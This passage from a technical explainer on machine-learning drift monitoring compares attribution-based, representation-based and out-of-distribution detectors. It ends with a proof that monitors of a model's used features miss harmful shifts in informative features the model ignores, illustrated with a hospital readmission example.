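$$\phi_1 = a x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(b x_1 - a x_2).$$

When $a = b = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, both methods give $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of −1 if the features are uncorrelated. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the interventional attributions don't change, but the conditional ones become 1.8 and −1.8. Mougan and colleagues' formula for the expected prediction when one feature is known omits part of that feature's effect, but their conclusion is correct for conditional attributions.

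This result holds only if the software re-estimates the correlation from the live data. If it kept the reference correlation of zero, the conditional attributions would be the same as the interventional ones. The drift in this example thus comes from a change in how the software divides a prediction among the features, not from a change in the prediction itself.

A monitor that tests each feature's interventional attributions separately will miss this change, as Taly and Sato warn. Prediction drift would detect it, because the variance of $x_1 + x_2$ rises from 2 to 3.6. If the outcome is a linear function of the features, the change does no harm.

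The disagreement disappears when features interact. If the model is $x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent in the reference data, each feature's interventional attribution is half the product. When the correlation between the features rises from 0 to $\rho$, so does the average product. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on an outcome of this kind and raised the correlation from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each dataset, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found no difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the p-values for their attributions were below $10^{-147}$.

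### How the detector compares with other monitors

Mougan and colleagues tested several monitors on two main kinds of shift. In the first test, the outcome was $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, the model was again a set of boosted trees, and they raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in steps from 0 to 1. In the second, they trained a model to predict income on US data that left out one ethnic group, then gave it live data with a growing share of that group. The model's features did not include ethnicity. They ran this test with a logistic regression and with boosted trees.

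The numbers below are Pearson correlations between each monitor's score and the size of the shift. A value of 1 means that the score rose in a straight line as the shift grew.

| Monitor | Changing correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
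| Wasserstein distance on predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| NDCG of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The detector is the only monitor that scores at least 0.98 in every column, but its advantage is small. The Wasserstein distance on the predictions is close behind throughout and doesn't require attributions. For the unseen group, the plain Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the inputs does slightly better than the detector, though Mougan and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant. The detector's clearest advantage over a score for the predictions is that it also identifies the features responsible.

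The low score of the classifier on inputs needs an explanation, because the attributions are computed from the inputs and so, by the data-processing inequality, can't carry more information about the shift. A linear classifier cannot detect a change of correlation in the inputs, because the average of each feature stays the same. Its score would vary only by chance, which would fit the value of 0.18. Mougan and colleagues don't name the classifier they used for this comparison. They cite earlier work with a tree-based one, which should detect a strong correlation, since nearly all the live cases would lie close to a diagonal line. The low score may therefore reflect the choice of classifier more than a lack of information in the inputs.

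NDCG did badly, as its formula would suggest. Its score tended to level off once the unseen group made up 20% to 40% of the live data, presumably because the ranking had stopped changing by then.

The correlations also don't measure how much a score changes. A score that rose from 0.500 to 0.501 in a perfectly straight line would have a correlation of 1, even though no team would notice the change. In one comparison with the unseen group, the detector's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63 for every combination of deployed model and detector, which is a weak separation. A monitor that tracks the size of a shift also doesn't necessarily track the harm it does. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

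Other tests support the claim that the detector depends on the model as well as the data. Decision trees with only one or two levels showed almost no explanation shift when the unseen group appeared, while deeper trees showed a clear one. Mougan and colleagues also trained models on data from California in 2014 and applied them to other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California had changed least by 2018. For the income model, Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the attributions to place of birth. For a model that predicted whether young adults still lived at the same address as a year before, the main difference in Puerto Rico was citizenship, a contrast between the models that monitoring the inputs alone could not have revealed.

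The detector can also use LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the cases around it. Mougan and colleagues found that LIME detected shifts about as well as Shapley values but took far longer to compute, and that its explanations can be unstable.

### Attributions in an emergency department

One of the earlier studies to track attributions over time used hospital records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained boosted trees to predict whether patients arriving at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department would be admitted. They trained the model on 40,309 attendances beginning in April 2019. Its AUROC was 0.856 on 37,367 later attendances before the pandemic, and 0.826 on 4,726 during it.

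Duckworth and colleagues calculated Shapley values for each attendance, divided each feature's absolute value by the total for that attendance so that the shares added up to 1, and then averaged the shares by week. They divided by the total because patients in the pandemic were sicker and more likely to be admitted, which made the attributions larger in general. However, dividing hides any change in overall size, such as a doubling of every attribution, and such a change might itself be a warning.

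The shares for respiration rate and mode of arrival rose around the first lockdown, and the shares for the recorded complaint fell. Mode of arrival may have gained share because fewer people walked in with minor injuries, which changed what arriving by ambulance or on foot implied about a patient. The recorded complaint may have lost share because the hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff more often entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult", which gave the model little information.

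Duckworth and colleagues suggest that changes in feature attributions could prompt a team to retrain a model before its performance drops significantly. In the first weeks of March 2020, patients' behaviour had already changed, but the weekly AUROC had not yet fallen by a statistically detectable amount. However, respiration rate's share of the attributions also peaked in December 2019, perhaps because of the flu season, while the model stayed accurate. That peak would be useful to a hospital looking for early signs of respiratory illness, but a team deciding whether to retrain the model would count it as a false alarm. The study sets no alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how often the method would have been right.

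They also argue that if performance falls while the attributions stay stable, the cause must be concept shift. That claim is too strong, because a shift in an informative feature that the model ignores would produce the same pattern.

### Stable rankings in failing models

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, give the most direct evidence that attributions can look stable while a model's performance drops. They trained random forests and boosted trees on four real datasets and a synthetic one, in most cases added noise to the test inputs, and compared the features with the highest mean absolute Shapley values before and after. On the synthetic data, the noise cut the random forest's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85 but left the top five features and their order unchanged.

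Zafar and colleagues found a similar problem with COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that researchers often use to study unfair predictions. They shifted age and race in the test data. Among people who did not reoffend, the share that the random forest flagged as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was never among the top five features by Shapley value, so the ranking did not reveal the problem.

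These results cover only which features rank highest and in what order. Like NDCG, such comparisons ignore the size and sign of the attributions, and the test does not show that the full distribution of attributions stayed the same. Monitoring the predictions might also have worked well on the COMPAS data. If about half of the protected group did not reoffend, those figures imply that the share of the whole group flagged by the model rose by about 28 percentage points. A team can measure that share without waiting for outcomes.

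Zafar and colleagues propose combining several signals and calling for an audit when any of them raises an alarm. Besides the Shapley rankings, their framework uses a test for drift in all the inputs together, an estimate of accuracy based on the model's own probabilities, and a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model. They find that the tree is much more sensitive to noise than the Shapley rankings.

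The sensitivity of Zafar and colleagues' framework isn't clearly an advantage. On consumer spending data with one type of noise, the random forest's AUROC was 87.00% before the noise and 86.99% after. The Shapley rankings correctly stayed almost the same, but only two of the imitation tree's top five features stayed in its top five. The framework raised an alarm in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model, including nine in which the AUROC fell by less than one percentage point. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cases in which no alarm was due, and that combining signals may cause alert fatigue. A framework that always raises an alarm under drift is no better at recognising harmful shifts than an unweighted test on the inputs.

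### What replaces the commercial monitors

Both of the large commercial services that monitor attributions are being wound down. Google Cloud's version requires customers to turn on Vertex Explainable AI, which computes the attributions. Google deprecated that product on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Its attribution monitoring will presumably end then too, unless Google finds another source of attributions. Google recommends the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as replacements for Vertex Explainable AI. These compute attributions, but teams that switch to them have to store and compare the attributions and set up alerts themselves.

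Amazon stopped accepting new customers for SageMaker Model Monitor on 30 July 2026. According to AWS, existing customers can continue to use the service, but it will get no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source solutions that use the Evidently library and run in the customer's own account. AWS claims that the replacement covers attribution drift, but the document's instructions deal only with drift in the inputs, model quality and bias.

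The replacement's standard drift check computes PSI and Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for every feature, regardless of its importance to the model. For batches of predictions, it raises an alarm by default when more than 30% of the features drift. A fault in one feature of a 300-feature model would therefore not trigger an alarm, even if the model relied on that feature heavily. A lighter version raises an alarm when more than 5% of features drift or when any feature on a list of critical ones does. The customer chooses the list, so this version accounts for feature importance only if the customer selects features on that basis.

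A team can still monitor attributions with free software. Mougan and colleagues have published their detector as a Python package, skshift. A team could also compute Shapley values for the reference and live cases, using the same reference cases to fill in missing features, and run the ordinary drift tests on those values as though they were features.

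## Drift in the part of a network's representation that its output uses

Scoring features one at a time works for income or age because each means something on its own, but a single pixel means very little. If a camera moves slightly, nearly every pixel changes value although the pictures show the same things, and a monitor that scores each pixel would report hundreds of drifting features. Monitors for image and text models can instead compare the vectors that the network computes from its inputs.

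### What the last layer cancels

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an input into a vector $h$, called its representation or embedding, which often has hundreds of entries. The last layer of a classifier then computes one score per class,

$$z = Wh + b,$$

where training has fixed the weights $W$ and the constants $b$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

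Any $h$ can be written as $h = h_{\text{used}} + h_{\text{null}}$, where $W h_{\text{null}} = 0$. The second part lies in the *null space* of $W$, the set of directions that the last layer maps to zero. No change in $h_{\text{null}}$, however large, affects any score.

For example, let $b = 0$ and

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The two scores are the first two entries of $h$, and the third entry has no effect.

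| $h$ | Scores | Probabilities | What differs from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 88%, 12% | |
| (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0) | 88%, 12% | $h$ only |
| (5, 3, 0) | (5, 3) | 88%, 12% | $h$ and the scores |
| (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2) | 50%, 50% | $h$, the scores and the probabilities |

The third row differs from the first by 3 in both scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies each $e^{z_k}$ by $e^c$, which cancels in the fraction. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. So the scores depend on two of the three directions in $h$, and the probabilities depend on just one. (This holds for softmax only. A network that applies a separate sigmoid function to each score would change its outputs from 88% and 50% to 99% and 95%.)

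A monitor of the probabilities, such as black box shift detection, would therefore miss a population that moved from the first row to the second or third. A monitor of the scores would miss only the move to the second row, and a monitor of $h$ would detect both moves. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the network computes the scores from $h$ and the probabilities from the scores.

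In real networks the cancelled part can be very large. If $h$ has 512 entries and there are ten classes, $W$ cancels at least 502 directions and softmax at least one more. But if there are more classes than entries in $h$, as in some networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, $W$ may cancel nothing.

### Why a monitor might ignore the cancelled directions

Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly brighter images. If the hospital's classifier has learned to ignore brightness, the change may move $h$ only in directions that $W$ maps to zero. A test on all of $h$ would then raise a false alarm. The same could happen with a new background in product photographs or a new house style in news articles. Monitoring only $h_{\text{used}}$ removes this nuisance variation, just as an importance weight of zero removes drift in a feature the model doesn't use.

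*Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (Castellani, 2021) takes a similar approach. Its method uses outcomes during training to shape a low-dimensional embedding, then monitors that embedding without outcomes. Castellani reports that, on nine benchmark datasets, the method detected drift that affected classification and ignored drift that did not. In the chest X-ray study by Badea and colleagues, a test on a hidden layer raised far more alarms than a test on the raw outputs, which shows how sensitive the full representation can be.

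### Evidence that the unused directions reveal novelty

The opposing case comes from research on *out-of-distribution detection*, which tries to recognise individual inputs unlike anything in the training data. Researchers usually report an AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random novel input higher than a random ordinary one.

One popular score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance from $h$ to the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction:

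$$M(h) = \min_c \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_{i,c}^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $y_{i,c}$ is the distance from the average of class $c$ along the $i$-th principal component, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference data along that component. The components are perpendicular directions, ordered from most variance to least. Dividing by the variance makes small departures count heavily along components with low variance. A departure of 1 adds 0.25 to the sum if the variance is 4, and 100 if the variance is 0.01.

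Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed this score in 2018 as a measure of how confident the classifier should be. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that it works for a different reason. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and split the 512 components of its representation into the first 9 and the other 503. They tested how well a simple classifier identified the class from each group, and how well each group distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

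| Components | Classification accuracy | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The components that are nearly useless for classification detected the novel images as well as the full set did. The classification and detection tests computed the components slightly differently. But a version of the distance that ignored the classes used the same components as the classification test, and it also scored 0.939 with only the last 503 components.

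This result is about low-variance directions, so it does not directly concern the null space, the directions that $W$ cancels. The two probably overlap a lot here. Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of nine components arbitrary, but the probabilities of ten classes can depend on at most nine directions.

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) introduces NuSA, the share of the vector's length that lies in the used directions, $\lVert h_{\text{used}} \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. A low score means that more of the vector lies in the null space, and marks it as an outlier. In the worked example, NuSA is 1 for (2, 0, 0) and $2/\sqrt{29} = 0.37$ for (2, 0, 5). It is also 1 for (5, 3, 0), which lies entirely in the used directions.

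Cook and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding strong noise from a network's null space to an image. The network could not distinguish the noisy image from the original. Their argument is exact for the vector that enters any one layer. They extend it to inputs several layers back by assuming that the effects of two inputs add, which is generally false because of the non-linear functions between layers.

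Cook and colleagues then trained small networks on each of the 252 possible sets of five CIFAR-10 classes, treating the other five as unknown. NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, including one based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. This is weak evidence, because the small networks received their inputs from a larger one that had trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" classes were not really new. The training method is also puzzling. They add NuSA to the quantity that training minimises, which as written would push the known classes towards low scores, even though a low score marks an outlier at test time.

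The idea did better in a larger test in *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which used a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On pictures of textures, the NuSA score reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.869 for the best score computed from the network's probabilities. Wang and colleagues preferred a related quantity, the *residual*, the length of the part of $h$ outside the directions where the training data vary most.

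Their own method, ViM (virtual-logit matching), treats the residual as the score of an extra, virtual class that stands for novel inputs. It multiplies the residual by a constant $\alpha$ that brings it to the same average size as the largest real score, then applies softmax to all the scores together. Ranking inputs by the extra class's probability is equivalent to ranking them by

$$\alpha \lVert r \rVert - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

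where $r$ is the part of $h$ that the residual measures. An input looks novel if it has a large residual or low scores for every known class. If the reference data in the worked example vary only in the first two entries, moving from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5) raises the ViM score by $5\alpha$. Moving to (5, 3, 0) lowers it by 3, so the input looks more ordinary than before. A monitor of the probabilities would miss both moves.

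| Novel images | Largest class score | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.817 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-O, chosen to fool detectors | 0.630 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.915 |
| iNaturalist, plant and animal species | 0.868 | 0.768 | 0.893 |

The residual was far better than the largest class score on the first two sets and worse on the last two. ViM averaged 0.909 over the four sets, and the next best of the nine methods, the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.866. ViM gained least on the species photographs, which also had the smallest residuals. The pattern also depends on the network. With a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger collection, the residual averaged 0.929 and the largest class score 0.946, so the unused directions alone no longer had an advantage.

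### When the unused directions drown the signal

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Kamoi and Kobayashi. Its main test used a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the novel ones. The novel images differed from the ordinary ones in the 120 components with the most variance and hardly at all in the rest. The class-blind distance that had worked well on house numbers scored 0.529, little better than chance.

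Ren and colleagues simulated data with 1,024 independent directions, only one of which distinguished novel cases from ordinary ones. In that direction, a novel case lay on average 8 standard deviations from the nearest known class, which adds about $8^2 = 64$ to its squared distance. But each of the other 1,023 directions adds about 1 to the squared distance of every case, novel or not, and their total has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2 \times 1023} \approx 45$. The signal is not much larger than this noise, and the AUROC for detecting novel cases was only 0.83.

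Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a second distance, measured from the average of all the training data with the spread of all the data:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(h) = M_c(h) - M_0(h).$$

In directions where the classes don't differ, the two terms are almost equal and cancel. The AUROC rose to 1 in the simulation. On the CIFAR images it rose from 0.749 to 0.810, but the network's highest class probability, a much simpler score, reached 0.801. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was slightly better, at 0.944 compared with 0.931.

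The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, and they caused activity along many directions that had previously shown little. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same sort of photograph, so the differences between the two datasets resemble the differences among the known classes.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found that the plain Mahalanobis distance performed poorly when the novel classes resembled the known ones. Adjusting the estimate of the spread raised the plain distance's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 and also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance.

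Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no such adjustment can solve the problem in general. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, they used the novel images to choose the number of principal components that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a team that doesn't know what will change cannot choose them in advance. ViM and the relative distance estimate the relevant directions from the training data alone, and Li and colleagues found that neither was consistently better than the plain distance. For the vision transformers, the gains were negligible or negative.

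This result counts against both sides of the dispute. It gives no reason to expect that evidence of a change will always appear in the directions the output uses, or always in those it doesn't use.

### Novelty and harm

These studies measured whether a detector recognised novel inputs, not whether the inputs increased the model's error. Most of the benchmarks use inputs from classes that were absent from the model's training data. The model misclassifies every such input, so these benchmarks favour detectors that respond to any novelty. By contrast, inputs from a new scanner still belong to the model's classes, and the model may classify them as accurately as before.

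Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately build networks whose predictions stay the same under such changes, so they consider using the predictions as an alarm for covariate shift to be at odds with good design. That is a fair objection to a detector meant to report every shift. But a monitor meant to report only harmful shifts should not raise an alarm about a change the model handles well.

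The unused directions may still matter for a model's error, because they can contain information about the outcome that the last layer doesn't use. Movement into these directions can also be a symptom of failure. *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) cites work that describes "null space occupancy" as a way networks fail on shifted data, presumably because whatever moves into the null space no longer affects the scores. A team could score drift in $h_{\text{used}}$ and $h_{\text{null}}$ separately and treat an alarm from $h_{\text{null}}$ alone as less urgent, much as DataRobot's chart marks drift in unimportant features yellow.

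### One strange input or a shifted population

An out-of-distribution detector tests one input at a time, while a drift monitor tests a population, so their results can differ. If the share of cats among the images sent to an animal classifier rises from 30% to 60%, the population has shifted although no single image is unusual. Conversely, a detector set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs rejects 5% of them even when nothing has changed.

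A population of images also gives much stronger evidence than a single image. Suppose a score separates novel images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, the two averages differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, far too little to judge one image. If 1,000 novel images are compared with a much larger reference set, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which is clear evidence. If only a tenth of the live images are novel, the gap in the averages is a tenth as large, and equally strong evidence takes 100,000 images.

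*Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman and Dube, 2020) describes an early population monitor based on representations. The method reduces the vector from the layer before the output to a single number per image, then applies a test that runs continuously as images arrive. The test uses a loss function that penalises both false alarms and slow detection.

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriftLens, a more recent monitor that works in two phases.

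1. Before deployment, it collects the vectors $h$ for the reference data and describes them by their average and covariance, as though they followed a normal distribution. It does this once for all the data and once for each predicted class, and sets an alarm threshold for the distance between distributions.
2. In use, it divides the live data into windows of fixed size, computes the same averages and covariances, and measures their distance from the reference. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds the threshold, and the distances for each class show which predictions the change affects most.

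Estimating the covariance of a vector with 512 entries requires at least 512 independent examples. With ten classes, the per-class estimates would need a window of more than 5,000 inputs. DriftLens therefore first compresses the vectors to their main principal components.

This compression can hide some shifts from the monitor. If the third entry of $h$ in the worked example is always close to 0 in the reference data, a compression to two components fitted on those data discards it, and the monitor misses a shift of the whole population to (2, 0, 5). Kamoi and Kobayashi found the evidence of novelty in directions like this one, which vary little in the reference data. DriftLens also responds to shifts that don't affect the output. It would still register a shift to (5, 3, 0), which leaves every probability unchanged, because it uses $W$ only through the predicted classes.

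Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on text, image and audio classifiers. It detected drift better than earlier methods in 15 of 17 cases, took at most 0.2 seconds per check, and was at least five times faster than the others. The distance it computes had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the severity of the drift. This does not show that the distance correlates with lost accuracy, and they note that without outcomes one can detect only changes in the distribution of the inputs.

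### What training discards before the last layer

Everything so far assumes that $h$ still contains evidence of a change. Training gives a network no reason to keep information that doesn't help with its task, and earlier layers may discard it before the last layer does.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the vectors for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated novel from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.537. A network needs to recognise something like fur or a face to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and dogs have both.

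Suppose that dogs gradually replace the cats in the live data. The network would presumably call most of the dogs cats, so the mix of predicted classes would hardly change. The vectors would hardly move either, in the used directions or the null space, although nearly all the "cat" predictions would be wrong. Comparing windows instead of single images helps only if the windows are large and contain many dogs.

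Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. To estimate the best result any detector could get from a network's vectors, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of both ordinary and novel images, which no real monitor could do. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect when the novel classes were similar to the known ones.

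A team can avoid losing the information that a classifier discards by monitoring a representation that does not come from the deployed model. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, a joint kernel test on small samples detected more shifts when it used images compressed by an untrained network than when it used the classifier's probabilities. An untrained network has not learned to discard anything in particular. But because such a monitor does not depend on the deployed model, it will also raise alarms for changes in lighting or background that the model handles well.

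## Harmful shift in informative features that the model does not use

A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks may fail on dogs because training discarded the information that distinguishes dogs from cats. A model for tabular data can fail in a similar way if it ignores a column that helps to predict the outcome, although that column is still in the team's database.

Taly and Sato give a small example in an endnote to their post on attribution monitoring. The outcome is the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The model predicts $\hat y = x_1$.

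| Data | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, first half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference, second half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live, first half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Live, second half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but the model-aware measures don't change. In both datasets, half the predictions are 1, the interventional attribution of $x_1$ is 0.5 in half the cases and −0.5 in the rest, and that of $x_2$ is always zero. A monitor with fixed weights gives $x_2$ zero weight, so the drift in $x_2$ doesn't count even though it is as large as possible. This is pure covariate shift, because the outcome is the XOR of the two features in both datasets.

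### How the error rises when the used features stay the same

Let $S$ be the features that the model uses and $U$ the recorded features that it doesn't use, with values $s$ and $u$ for a single case. The *conditional risk* $r(s,u)$ is the model's expected error on cases with those values. Under covariate shift, $r$ is the same function in the reference and live data, because neither the model nor the probability of each outcome given $s$ and $u$ has changed. The model's overall error is the average of $r$ over the cases it receives, so

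$$R_{\text{live}} - R_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{live}}[r(S,U)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r(S,U)].$$

The model's output depends on $s$ alone. Its error also depends on the outcome, though, and the outcome depends on $u$ if $U$ is informative. For a yes/no outcome, suppose the model gives a probability $m(s)$ and the true probability is $\pi(s,u)$. The expected Brier score is then

$$r(s,u) = m(s)^2 + \bigl(1 - 2m(s)\bigr)\,\pi(s,u).$$

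When the true risk $\pi$ varies with $u$, the error also varies with $u$, unless the model predicts exactly 50%. If the model predicts less than 50%, the error rises with $\pi$.

Now suppose that $S$ has the same distribution in both datasets. Writing $p$ for the reference data and $q$ for the live data, the change in error is

$$R_{\text{live}} - R_{\text{ref}} = \sum_s p(s) \sum_u \bigl[q(u \mid s) - p(u \mid s)\bigr]\, r(s,u).$$

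The error rises if, among cases with the same values of the features the model uses, a larger share now have values of $u$ for which the model does badly. In the XOR example, the model is always right when $x_2 = 0$ and always wrong when $x_2 = 1$, and $x_2$ has shifted from 0 to 1 in every case.

To someone who sees only the used features, this looks like concept shift. The probability of an outcome given $s$ is an average over the unused features:

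$$p(y \mid s) = \sum_u p(y \mid s,u)\, p(u \mid s).$$

Under covariate shift, the first factor stays fixed but the second can change, so $p(y \mid s)$ can change too. In the XOR example, the outcome equals $x_1$ in the reference data and $1 - x_1$ in the live data.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model that learns from the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, and is then used at a rehabilitation centre on people who recently smoked. Their risk at a given level of obesity differs from that of the general population. If smoking is the only other thing that changed, adding it to the inputs makes the relation between inputs and outcome stable again. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same point about the representations networks compute. Covariate shift can hold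 for the inputs but fail for the representation, and in general it carries over only if the representation is invertible, meaning that it loses no information.

This widens the limitation that Mougan and colleagues acknowledge for pure concept shift. Their detector can be unsafe to use even when the relation between the recorded data and the outcome is stable, because a change in an unused column can still alter the relation between the used features and the outcome.

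### A worked clinical example

The model discussed earlier estimates the risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days from age, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital also records whether a patient who needed a place on the rehabilitation ward went home without one, but the model doesn't use this flag. In one score band, where all patients get the same estimate, those without the flag have a 10% risk of returning and those with it have a 40% risk.

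In the reference data, 5% of these patients have the flag. The hospital then closes many of its rehabilitation beds, and the share rises to 50%. The closure does not affect anyone's age, diagnoses or laboratory results, so the flag spreads independently of $S$.

| | Reference data | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the flag | 5% | 50% |
| True risk of return | 11.5% | 25% |
| Model's estimate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
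| Brier score | 0.102 | 0.206 |

Of 1,000 patients, the hospital expects 115 to return, but 250 do. The conditional risk, measured by the Brier score, is 0.090 for patients without the flag and 0.321 for those with it. The share of patients with the flag rose by 45 percentage points, so the overall Brier score rose by $0.45 \times (0.321 - 0.090) = 0.104$.

Estimating the model's performance from its own probabilities doesn't help. A well-calibrated estimate of 11.5% implies a Brier score of $0.115 \times 0.885 = 0.102$. The model's estimate is the same after the closure, so the calculated score is too. Methods of this kind are known to fail under concept shift, but here they fail even though the relation between the hospital's full records and the outcome has not changed.

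### Why monitors of the used features cannot detect it

The model-aware measures fail to detect the shift in both examples because of what they compute, so a better threshold or a larger sample would not help. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the used features have the same joint distribution in the live data as in the reference data. A batch of live values of $S$ is then statistically indistinguishable from a fresh batch of reference values.
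2. A monitor computes a score $T$ from the live values of $S$ and from things that do not depend on the live data, such as the model, the stored reference cases and any random numbers for shuffling. $T$ therefore has the same distribution as it would if nothing had changed.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when $T$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The probability of an alarm is therefore $\Pr_{\text{live}}(T > c) = \Pr_{\text{ref}}(T > c)$, which is the false-alarm rate.

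The proof covers any measure that depends on the live data only through $S$. This includes prediction drift, because the model computes its predictions from $S$. It also includes Google's and Amazon's attribution scores and the Explanation Shift Detector, provided they use interventional values. For these values, the software fills in missing features from the reference cases, so the attributions of the used features depend only on $s$, and those of the unused features are always zero. The proof also covers SWIFT, and importance-weighted scores when the unused features have a weight of zero. For a neural network, it covers any monitor of the used part of the representation, if that part keeps its distribution.

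A monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches will still raise alarms on 5% of batches after the rehabilitation beds close, whether a batch holds 100 patients or a million. Waiting longer raises the chance of an alarm at some point, but only as much as it would if the beds had stayed open.

In practice, the features the model uses seldom stay exactly the same. Suppose 60% of patients with the flag are over 70, compared with 50% of the others. When the flag's share rises from 5% to 50%, the share of patients over 70 rises from 50.5% to 55%. The PSI of this change is 0.008, far below the usual alarm level of 0.25, although a significance test on 1,000 live patients would usually detect it. Even then, the alert would be for age, and someone who checked would find that the change in age had hardly affected the predictions.

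### What conditional attributions and late outcomes can still reveal

Conditional attributions are an exception to the proof, because they can give credit to an unused feature that is correlated with used ones. In the earlier example with $f(x) = x_1$ and a correlation of 0.8, the unused feature $x_2$ gets an attribution of $0.4x_2$. If $x_2$ rises by 1 on average in the live data while $x_1$ keeps its distribution, and the software still uses the relation between the features that it learned from the reference data, the average attribution of $x_2$ rises by 0.4 and that of $x_1$ falls by 0.4. Predictions don't change, but monitoring the attributions could raise an alarm.

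The alarm would not distinguish harmful drift from benign drift, because it would be the same if $x_2$ had no effect on the outcome. If the software re-estimates the relation from the live data, it also subtracts the new average of $x_2$, and the alarm disappears unless the correlation has changed too. In the clinical example, the flag is informative but independent of the used features, so even its conditional attribution is zero and its drift would raise no alarm.

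In the XOR example, the reference data contain no case with $x_2 = 1$, so they don't determine the expected prediction for such cases. The software would have to extrapolate, and the result would depend on how it did so.

Outcomes reveal that the model is failing, but a method that explains the failure feature by feature may attribute it to the wrong one. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) presents TRIPODD, a test that uses outcomes to find the features behind a change in a model's error. For each feature, it measures how much the error falls when that feature is added to some subset of the others, with the missing ones set to zero, and compares these reductions between old and new data.

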